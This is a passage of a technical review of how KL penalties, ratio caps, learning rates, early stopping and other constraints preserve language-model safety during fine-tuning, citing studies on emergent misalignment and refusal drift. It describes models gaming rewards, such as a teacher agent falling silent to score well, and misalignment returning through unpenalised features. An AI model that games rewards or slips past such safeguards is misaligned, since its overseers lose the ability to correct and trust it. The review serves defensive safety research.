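A penalty averages the model's change over the training prompts, so the change can be large on a few prompts even when the average is small. If 1% of the prompts are harmful requests, an average of 0.1 nats allows up to 10 nats on those requests. If none are, the penalty doesn't directly limit the change on harmful requests.

A developer can help preserve a model's refusals by adding harmful requests to the training prompts and giving every answer to them the same reward. When all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the penalised optimum is the reference model itself, for any β above zero. The penalty would therefore pull the model back towards its original refusals on these requests, without opposing the training task there. This protects only the kinds of request the developer thought to include.

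The bound on forgetting that Luo and colleagues proved guarantees a small drop in refusals only if the model stays very close to its starting model on harmful requests. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens, an average forward KL of 0.0001 nats per token on those requests still allows the refusal rate to fall by 22 points. To guarantee a fall of no more than 5 points, the KL must be at most 0.000005 nats per token.

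### How much harm fits into one nat

A small distance can still permit a large rise in a rare behaviour. Sort all possible answers to a prompt into harmful and harmless, and let p be the share of harmful ones under the reference model and q their share after training. Merging answers into groups never increases a KL divergence, so the reverse KL satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \ge q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

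*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this inequality to show how far a model must move to solve problems it rarely solves, and the same inequality applies to harm. A policy that keeps the starting model's relative odds within each group makes the two sides of the inequality equal, so the KL alone can't give a tighter bound.

The table shows how high q can go when p is 0.01%. Pinsker's inequality, which lies behind Luo and colleagues' bound, says that no event's probability can change by more than the square root of half the KL. The last column applies the same limit to the logarithm of the largest probability ratio:

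| Limit | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Pinsker | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.38% | 1.1% | 7.1% | 0.0101% |
| 0.1 nats | 2.3% | 9.6% | 22% | 0.011% |
| 1 nat | 15.5% | 63% | 71% | 0.027% |
| 5 nats | 62% | 99.3% | No limit | 1.5% |

If reverse KL is at most one nat, an answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 attempts can appear in one of every six or seven attempts by the trained model. The same limit on forward KL allows a much larger increase, because forward KL stays fairly small even when a new behaviour takes over most of the probability. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound than either because it doesn't account for how rare the answer was under the reference model.

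A KL limit of 0.01 nats on harmful requests would be meaningful. But at 9.2 nats of reverse KL, the harmful answer can become certain, and several runs described earlier moved much further than that from their starting models on their own tasks.

### Capping the ratio

A cap on probability ratios limits rare harms much more tightly than a KL limit does. Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely, so with 16 samples a harmful answer that starts at 0.01% cannot rise above 0.16%. A Rényi limit of order 2 is looser than the ratio cap but tighter than the KL limit, and allows the same answer to reach 1.3% at one nat.

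The idea predates current language models. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, an agent that ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. Choosing from the top 10% makes each of those actions ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high, even if nobody can say what the harms are.

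According to *When to use quantilization*, no strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than quantilization if the hidden part of the reward can only lower the total. If the hidden part can raise or lower the total by unlimited amounts, only exact imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer may pass over rare actions with enormous hidden benefits. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when they act repeatedly. If an agent can make an action ten times as likely in each of 20 turns, it can make the whole sequence of actions 10^20 times as likely.

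A language model has the same difficulty at every token. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, describes a version that enforces a ratio cap while the model writes, holding each token's probability to at most e^k times its probability under a safe model. The values of k add up over the answer, so a total of one nat spread evenly over 1,000 tokens would let no token become more than about 0.1% more likely. The paper mainly uses KL instead, on the grounds that a worst-case rule is too restrictive for copyright, where a single likely token seldom matters.

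The cap also limits useful answers as much as harmful ones. A new way of solving a problem that starts with a probability of 0.01% would stay below 0.03% at one nat.

### Close to an imperfect reference

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, enforced a hard KL limit and still got bad behaviour. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded when the student's replies were positive in sentiment. Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference model. A fixed KL penalty did not work because it was "swamped and ignored" once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also prevented learning.

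They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once the transcript contained several empty turns, the starting model, Mixtral, was also likely to produce more. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's teaching as better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. In longer conversations with the same budget, the agent was silent at least as often.

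The reference model only imitates the people who wrote its training data. KL divergences do not add up like distances, so a policy and those people can both be close to the reference model while the policy is infinitely far from the people. For example, a policy within 10 nats of the reference model can have the teacher in a conversation keep saying nothing, provided the reference model does this in at least about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that it happens even that often in real conversations.

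Cohen and colleagues' theory explains why this gets worse in new situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator must give some probability to people following a simple rule in circumstances the data never covered. If adding the rule to a program that predicts people takes 20 bits, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−20) of the probability, so a policy can follow the rule with a KL divergence of at most 14 nats from the imitator. More data helps extremely slowly. Language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, and Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment supports only parts of the theory. They propose a pessimistic imitator that requests help when plausible models of the people make different predictions, but nobody yet knows how to build one at scale.

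### The safety-drift theorem

The rare-event bounds assume the worst case, in which training spends the whole distance on harm. Whether it does depends on what the reward favours. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, make this precise for RLVR with a KL penalty. Their model treats an answer as following one of a finite number of paths, each with a fixed chance g of being correct and a fixed chance s of being safe. At the penalised optimum, the change in the safety rate on a prompt is

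$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,\,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}$$

The paper presents this as an upper bound, but its proof establishes an equality. The covariance is positive if safer paths are more often correct and negative if they are less often correct. If correctness and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same.

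Suppose 90% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are safe. The share of safe answers after training depends on how often each kind is correct:

| Correct among safe / unsafe answers | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% / 60% | 89.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 1% / 100% | 77% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

If the reward is independent of safety, that independence provides the guarantee. Closeness to the reference model adds nothing to it, so β makes no difference. If the reward is higher for unsafe answers, a large β helps, but a small one gives almost no protection.

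For prompts where independence fails, Cho and colleagues bound the change in the safety rate by the square root of the χ² divergence. The rate cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once the χ² divergence reaches 1. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the χ² divergence is 1.37, even though the reverse KL is only 0.41 nats.

The theorem also concerns prompts in the training objective, whereas the experiments test harmful requests that the mathematics and code training did not target. Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after fine-tuning on 1,418 such requests. Averaged over the RLVR models, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points. It rose by 24.8 points in two models trained with SFT on reasoning traces. The results on the largest set of requests are less uniform than the averages:

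| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| 7B mathematics model | RLVR, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| 7B mathematics model | RLVR, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| 7B instruction-tuned | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| 7B instruction-tuned | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| 32B instruction-tuned | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
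| 32B instruction-tuned | SFT, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| 32B instruction-tuned | SFT, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The improvement came from a mathematics model that answered most harmful requests at the start. All three models that started from instruction-tuned versions became somewhat more harmful on this set, and the 32B model's increase was well beyond sampling error. The comparison with SFT is also uneven, because the 32B model learned little from RLVR. Its score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the SFT models reached 53.3% and 60.0%.

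Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model, and also used early stopping. At those values, the exp(1/β) bound is so large that it rules out practically nothing. They did not run a comparison without the penalty, so their experiments cannot show that it preserved safety.

### When β is zero

Without a penalty, w is undefined and the theorem does not apply. Every policy that is always correct is optimal, including one that gives only the unsafe correct answers. The training procedure determines which of these policies a run reaches.

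Results from earlier sections show that implicit constraints also offer some guarantees in the idealised setting where the guarantees for penalties hold. In that setting, stopping at time t gives the same policy as a penalty of 1/t, so Cho and colleagues' formula applies with t in place of 1/β. *RL's Razor* proves that training on the model's own samples approaches the closest policy that is always correct, which corresponds to the last column of the table on safe answers. If the reward is independent of safety, that policy is as safe as the reference model. By contrast, DPO can move arbitrarily far from the reference model even though its loss includes that model.

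In real networks, a penalty still has the advantage of correcting drift that appears on its prompts, but neither theorem measures how much this helps safety.

### Proofs, measurements and track records

Enforcing a ratio cap while the model generates text gives a proven bound on the deployed system, regardless of what happened in training. The bounds for the penalised optimum are also proven, but they apply to a policy that training only approximates.

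A developer who keeps a copy of the starting model can measure KL after any kind of training. The rare-event table applies to each prompt, whether a penalty or a low learning rate kept the model close. If the reverse KL on a harmful request is 0.01 nats, a harmful answer that started with a probability of 0.01% now has a probability of at most 0.38%. But the average over 1,000 requests can be 0.01 nats even if one of them has a KL of 10 nats, and people who try to bypass refusals search for such requests. Sampling adds error too, since 1,000 samples have a 37% chance of missing an answer with a probability of 0.1%.

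Reading the sampled answers can be more informative than computing their KL. If none of 3,000 independent answers to a request is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers to that request is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. KL is more useful as an early warning during training, when judging thousands of answers at every checkpoint would be a lot of work.

The small average change after RLVR in Cho and colleagues' experiments gives weaker assurance, because it is a pattern in past runs and is evidence only about similar models trained on similar tasks. Mathematics and code problems seldom reward a model for being unsafe, so the covariance between reward and unsafe behaviour was probably small. But when an agent can finish more tasks by ignoring a restriction, the reward directly favours unsafe behaviour, and a good record on mathematics is little evidence of how far training will push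 the agent towards it.

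## Safety measurements under different constraints

The proofs about penalties apply only to idealised policies or very small distances, so finding out how much safety a real model keeps requires measurement. Elcock and colleagues made the broadest measurements, comparing SFT, SFT with a KL penalty and RLVR on the same tasks.

### Fifteen aspects of behaviour

They trained each of their four models on competition mathematics and, separately, on programming problems. They tested 15 aspects in six groups: safety, factuality, stability of opinions, social harm, instruction-following and controllability. The controllability scores come from two-option questions on matters such as accepting shutdown. They show which answer the model assigns a higher probability, and this may differ from what the model would do.

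Averaging over the two tasks gives 60 combinations of model and aspect, and the researchers ran an equivalence test on each. A score counts as equivalent to the original only if the data rule out a change of more than 5 points in either direction, so a noisy result is counted as undecided rather than unchanged.

| | Equivalent | Shifted | Undecided | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
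| SFT | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.96 points |
| RLVR | 47 | 3 | 10 | 1.53 points |

Under SFT, individual changes ranged from −26 to +18 points, with the largest in controllability and safety. The three shifts under RLVR all occurred in Llama-3.1-8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but also hallucinated more. These averages understate how much the scores changed, because a loss after training on mathematics and a gain after training on programming cancel out. Across the sub-scores, the average change under SFT was 8.76 points.

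The equivalence test accounts for random variation in the test questions but not in training. Elcock and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and task once, so another run could have produced different shifts.

### What else differed between SFT and RLVR

The two methods differed in more than the constraint. RLVR had a KL penalty with a β of 0.005, and plain SFT had no penalty. RLVR used a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while SFT peaked at 2 × 10⁻⁵ on mathematics and 10⁻⁵ on programming and made about twice as many updates. The learning rate summed over each run was nearly five times as large for SFT as for RLVR on mathematics and about twice as large on programming. The paper gives no reason for these rates and describes no search for better ones.

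In other experiments, Joshi and colleagues removed most of SFT's forgetting by lowering the learning rate, so the learning rate probably caused some of the drift here. RLVR's small drift fits the safety-drift theorem, which predicts no change at any penalty strength if the reward is independent of safety. The gap between 4.96 and 1.53 points therefore combines the effects of the penalty, the learning rate, the number of updates, the reward and the source of the training text.

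### Adding a KL penalty to SFT

The runs that added a KL penalty to SFT come closer to a controlled test, because the training settings that matter otherwise stayed the same. Elcock and colleagues ran them on two 3-billion-parameter models and counted 112 sub-scores:

| β | Equivalent | Shifted | Undecided | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 4.68 points |
| 0.05 | 30 | 33 | 49 | 4.26 points |
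| 0.10 | 35 | 27 | 50 | 3.80 points |
| 0.50 | 46 | 13 | 53 | 2.29 points |

The strongest penalty halved the drift, but it shrank some beneficial changes along with the harmful ones. Even with this penalty, the test confirmed that only 46 of the 112 scores had stayed within 5 points of the original. The 2.29 points are not directly comparable with RLVR's 1.53, because the RLVR figure covers more models and averages over sub-scores first.

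A β of 0.05 hardly reduced SFT's drift, even though it is ten times the value in the RLVR runs. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the penalty in SFT competes with a loss that keeps pulling the model towards solutions it didn't write, while the reward signal in GRPO vanishes once all the answers to a prompt are correct.

Elcock and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' average activations for examples with and without each of seven traits. SFT shrank this distance for several traits, including refusal, and RLVR mostly preserved it. The change in distance correlated with the change in behaviour, with coefficients of 0.57 to 0.95 in absolute value. For one model trained on mathematics, the distance for refusal was 87% of its original value at β = 0.05 and 92% at higher values of β.

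The researchers doubt that early stopping would solve the problem, because the model had often drifted substantially by the time it learned the task. Qwen2.5-3B's instruction-following score had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint of mathematics training and 11.8 points by the end. Some behaviours, such as flattery, got worse early and then partly recovered, even as the model's internal representations kept moving away from the original. Stopping early could leave those behaviours worse than finishing the run would.

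Other evidence points to early damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five updates on ordinary instruction data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid much of the safety training in two models, which went from complying with none of the harmful test requests to complying with 86% and 60% of them. Science knowledge and recall of news articles, which the models had also acquired through fine-tuning, declined much less.

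### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated everyday questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical, legal and financial advice. It also occurs in reinforcement learning when a model learns to exploit its reward.

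Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five ways to prevent it during fine-tuning:

- A KL penalty compares the model's predictions with the original model's on the training text.
- A feature-space penalty, LDIFS, charges for the squared distance between the two models' internal activations.
- Preventive steering adds a direction associated with "evil" answers to the activations during training, so the weights have less need to move that way themselves.
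- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, for a similar reason.
- Interleaving mixes harmless instruction data into the training set.

They also tried selecting which examples to interleave. They kept examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and removed refusals because these had made the trained models answer incoherently.

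They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then asked it general questions. The first two columns below average over these four datasets. The narrow task is giving the kind of bad answer in the training data, and it shows whether a defence blocks learning in general. The last two columns come from harmless tasks, namely arithmetic in which the symbols have swapped meanings and questions in Faroese:

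| | Misaligned on general questions | Narrow task | Redefined arithmetic | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| Feature-space penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 43.0% |
| 5% safe data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
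| 5% safe data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment but made the redefined arithmetic impossible to learn, because that task requires answers the original model rates as unlikely, and the penalty discourages them. The penalty did not lower the Faroese score, so its effect on learning depends on how far the new task departs from what the model already does. In a separate GRPO experiment on school mathematics, a KL penalty of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%, and a penalty of 1 lowered it to 61.3%, below the untrained model's 66.3%. Steering at its stronger setting lowered accuracy further, to 38.3%, while 5% of interleaved data did not reduce it.

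The feature-space penalty is as explicit as the KL penalty, but it did not improve safety. It also did not slow learning, even when Kaczér and colleagues raised its strength a hundredfold, which suggests that all the strengths they tried were too low to constrain the model.

Interleaved data, by contrast, is an implicit constraint by the definition used here, since the text came from another source and nothing in the loss refers to the original model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it protected about as well as the KL penalty and had smaller drawbacks. The ranking changed in a 32-billion-parameter model, where average misalignment was 30.3% without a defence, 2.8% with the KL penalty and 4.5% with 5% of selected data. Raising the share of selected data to 50% reduced misalignment to 0.3%.

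Kaczér and colleagues used LoRA adapters of rank 32 to train every model in their SFT experiments, including the undefended ones, but did not test low-rank adaptation as a defence. They also cite work that induced emergent misalignment with adapters of rank 1. A low rank evidently does not prevent emergent misalignment, although it may reduce other kinds of drift.

### How strong the penalty has to be

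The strength of the KL penalty made a large difference. These are averages over the same four datasets:

| Penalty strength | Misaligned on general questions | Narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |

Raising the strength from 0.03 to 0.1 removed most of the remaining misalignment and nearly half of the learning. These results are averages, and the effect varied widely between datasets. A strength of 0.01 removed 73% of the misalignment caused by insecure code but only 7% of that caused by bad legal advice. A developer who chose the strength using one dataset could therefore badly misjudge its effect on another.

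### When the penalty ends

A penalty acts only while it is part of the loss. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but that the misalignment spread beyond the narrow task after a small amount of further training without the penalty.

Soligo and colleagues argue that a model becomes misaligned in general more easily than on one topic, because general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights and is a more stable solution. The penalty can keep a model at the narrow solution, but further training without it moves the model to the general one. This matters when several parties train a model in turn, because the next party may not use the penalty.

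Yanagisawa and colleagues had more success with a penalty that faded to zero by the end of training. It stopped student models from picking up most of a hidden preference for an animal. But those models learned from ordinary-looking number lists and mathematics solutions, whereas training on openly bad advice keeps pushing a model towards misalignment.

Misalignment can also return while a penalty is still active. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalizes a few internal features instead of the whole output. The researchers compared a normal model with a misaligned one and picked 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the normal model and repair it in the misaligned one. During fine-tuning, the penalty applies only when one of these features moves beyond its value in a frozen copy of the original model, in the direction linked to misalignment.

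In Llama-3.1-8B trained on bad financial advice, a moderate penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 21% with hardly any side effects. Making the penalty a hundred times stronger cut misalignment to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Penalizing the same features also reduced misalignment with six other kinds of training data. Averaged over those six, the method gave a better trade-off between preventing misalignment and learning the narrow task than a KL penalty, inoculation or steering.

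These results came from a single pass over the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. It still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the penalised one, so changes to those layers were not needed to get around the penalty. When they searched the model again, they found new features in the same layer that could also control misalignment, and penalising these as well kept it lower. The original penalty had covered only 20 features, so longer training could bring misalignment back through others. A penalty on the model's outputs applies whichever features produce them, but only on the prompts where the trainer measures it.

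### Early stopping and small learning rates

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested implicit limits on the same problem. They fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using two random seeds, and saved checkpoints during each run. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its alignment score was significantly worse than that of the same model trained on secure code.

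Only two of the models, both above 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Three more became misaligned with only one. In five of the seven misaligned runs, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment.

The GPT-4o experiment used a learning rate of 3% of the default because checkpoints were not accessible. The lower rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

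The two papers measure different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Elcock and colleagues' doubts about early stopping. Schreiber and Goldstein subtract the effect of training on secure code, which leaves out the general drift that Elcock and colleagues observed. They also found the safe checkpoints by testing alignment after the fact, and counted a checkpoint as safe if the test detected no significant difference, which is weaker than showing equivalence.

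Early stopping worked much less well when models were trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task, and no checkpoint had learned 90% of the task and still had a clean alignment score. The alignment questions were partly about safety and harm, so the training taught much of what the test measured.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could produce a better model at the same training loss. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several schedules, some falling smoothly and some rising and falling in cycles. On 320 questions about harmful topics, no run scored more than about 2 points better on harmlessness than any run with a higher loss. In this setting, the schedule affected harmlessness mainly by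 changing how well the model learned the data. Rofin and colleagues found that the learning rate did matter at equal loss, but they measured general abilities, used smaller models and tested a wider range of rates.

### Constraining weights and activations together

A different line of work tries to preserve refusals with explicit constraints inside the network. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that constraining weights or activations alone is not enough. For one layer with weights W₀, input h₀ and activation function f, they approximate the change in the output as

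$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot (W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0)$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Holding the weights still leaves the first term, and holding the activations still leaves the second. The argument has a limit, however. For a fixed prompt, a layer's input changes only if weights in earlier layers change, so a constraint on all the weights would also hold the activations still. The argument applies to methods that constrain some of the weights, or only some directions of change.

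CWAC constrains both weight updates and internal features during fine-tuning. It first runs harmful requests through the original model and records the inputs to certain layers. It then removes the part of each weight update that would change those layers' response to the recorded inputs. It also penalises changes in internal features linked to refusal, measured on a fresh batch of harmful requests at every step.

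Peng and colleagues compared CWAC with plain SFT and five other defences. Lisa limits how far the weights move, ASFT keeps updates close to a direction associated with safety, and SPPFT freezes the layers most involved in refusals. SafeInstr adds safety examples to the data, and BEA adds safety examples with a hidden trigger. These are averages over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three harmless tasks:

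| | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.3% | 87.2% |
| BEA | 41.2% | 77.7% |
| Lisa | 35.5% | 74.0% |
| SafeInstr | 25.6% | 67.6% |
| SPPFT | 25.3% | 76.0% |
| ASFT | 24.9% | 78.1% |
| CWAC | 13.7% | 87.5% |

CWAC was the only defence that did not lower task accuracy. Versions with only its weight constraint or only its activation constraint also beat most of the other methods, but combining the two worked best. Explicit weight constraints did not consistently beat adding safety data. SafeInstr, which adds safety data, allowed fewer harmful answers than Lisa and about as many as ASFT and SPPFT, though it lowered accuracy more.

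The learning rate still mattered under all of these constraints. As Peng and colleagues raised it, the harmful share rose from 53% to 80% with SFT and from 35% to 68% with CWAC. They call CWAC much more stable, but its increase of 33 points was larger than SFT's 27. CWAC's explicit constraint did lower the harmful share at each learning rate.

### Are implicit constraints weaker?

Plain SFT at common settings drifts more on average than training with an explicit penalty. Elcock and colleagues' sweep is the cleanest evidence, because raising β alone halved the drift. This shows that adding a penalty helps at a given learning rate, but not whether a lower learning rate would have helped as much. In Joshi and colleagues' chemistry runs, SFT with a well-chosen learning rate preserved more jailbreak resistance than on-policy self-distillation did.

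Results on emergent misalignment allow a rough comparison of explicit and implicit constraints at similar levels of learning. On insecure code, a KL penalty of 0.03 removed 87% of the misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model and kept 97% of its performance on the narrow task. The low learning rate removed 76.5% in GPT-4o and kept 97.7%. On medical advice, the same KL penalty removed only 48% of the misalignment, and early stopping produced no checkpoint that had learned most of the task and was free of misalignment. The models and tests differ too much to rank the methods, but the training data seems to matter more here than whether the constraint is explicit.

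### Are they less predictable?

Results under implicit constraints vary between random seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports different harmfulness scores for models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings and different seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein's stopping points show what this means in practice. Each cell gives the last safe step out of about 40 and the share of the task learned by then:

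| | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, misalignment | Step 24, 97% | Step 12, 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, truthfulness | Step 20, 100% | Step 3, 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, truthfulness | Step 12, 0% | Step 32, 93% |

A stopping rule fixed in advance from one run would have failed in the other, so early stopping is a safeguard here only if the developer tests safety during every run.

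It is unclear whether explicit constraints reduce this variation. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's main results held over three seeds, but Elcock and colleagues ran each setting only once, as did Kaczér and colleagues in their main comparisons. The effects of explicit constraints also vary between settings, since the same KL penalty affected code and legal advice differently.

Some of the apparent unpredictability comes from small tests. When Zhang and colleagues used only 24 of the harmful-topic questions, the largest gap between runs was about 16 points instead of 2. Kaczér and colleagues' general test also has 24 items, made up of eight questions in three formats each.

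SFT changes some behaviours much more than others, and the training loss doesn't show these differences. Similarly, DPO training meant to encourage refusals can make them rarer through likelihood displacement. But these changes are partly predictable from the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training prompts in the original model's activations. After training, answers to closer prompts tended to be more harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so single prompts are harder to predict. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as turning advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Developers could use such distances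 to decide which behaviours to test first, whatever constraint they train under.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied only the type of constraint. Elcock and colleagues changed the strength of a penalty but did not try lower learning rates. Schreiber and Goldstein changed the learning rate and stopping point but did not test a penalty. Kaczér and colleagues compared an explicit penalty with an implicit alternative, but the alternative added training data. CWAC and several competing methods also use harmful requests or safety examples that plain SFT does not use, so their advantage may come from that data as much as from the constraint.

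To compare the constraints directly, researchers could fine-tune one model on one dataset with a KL penalty, a lower learning rate or early stopping, adjusting each constraint to reach the same task score. They would repeat every run with perhaps ten seeds and test safety on several hundred prompts. The average drop in safety would show which constraint is weakest, and the spread between seeds would show which is least predictable. Repeating the comparison on a second dataset without retuning would show whether settings that preserved safety on the first dataset also preserve it on the second.
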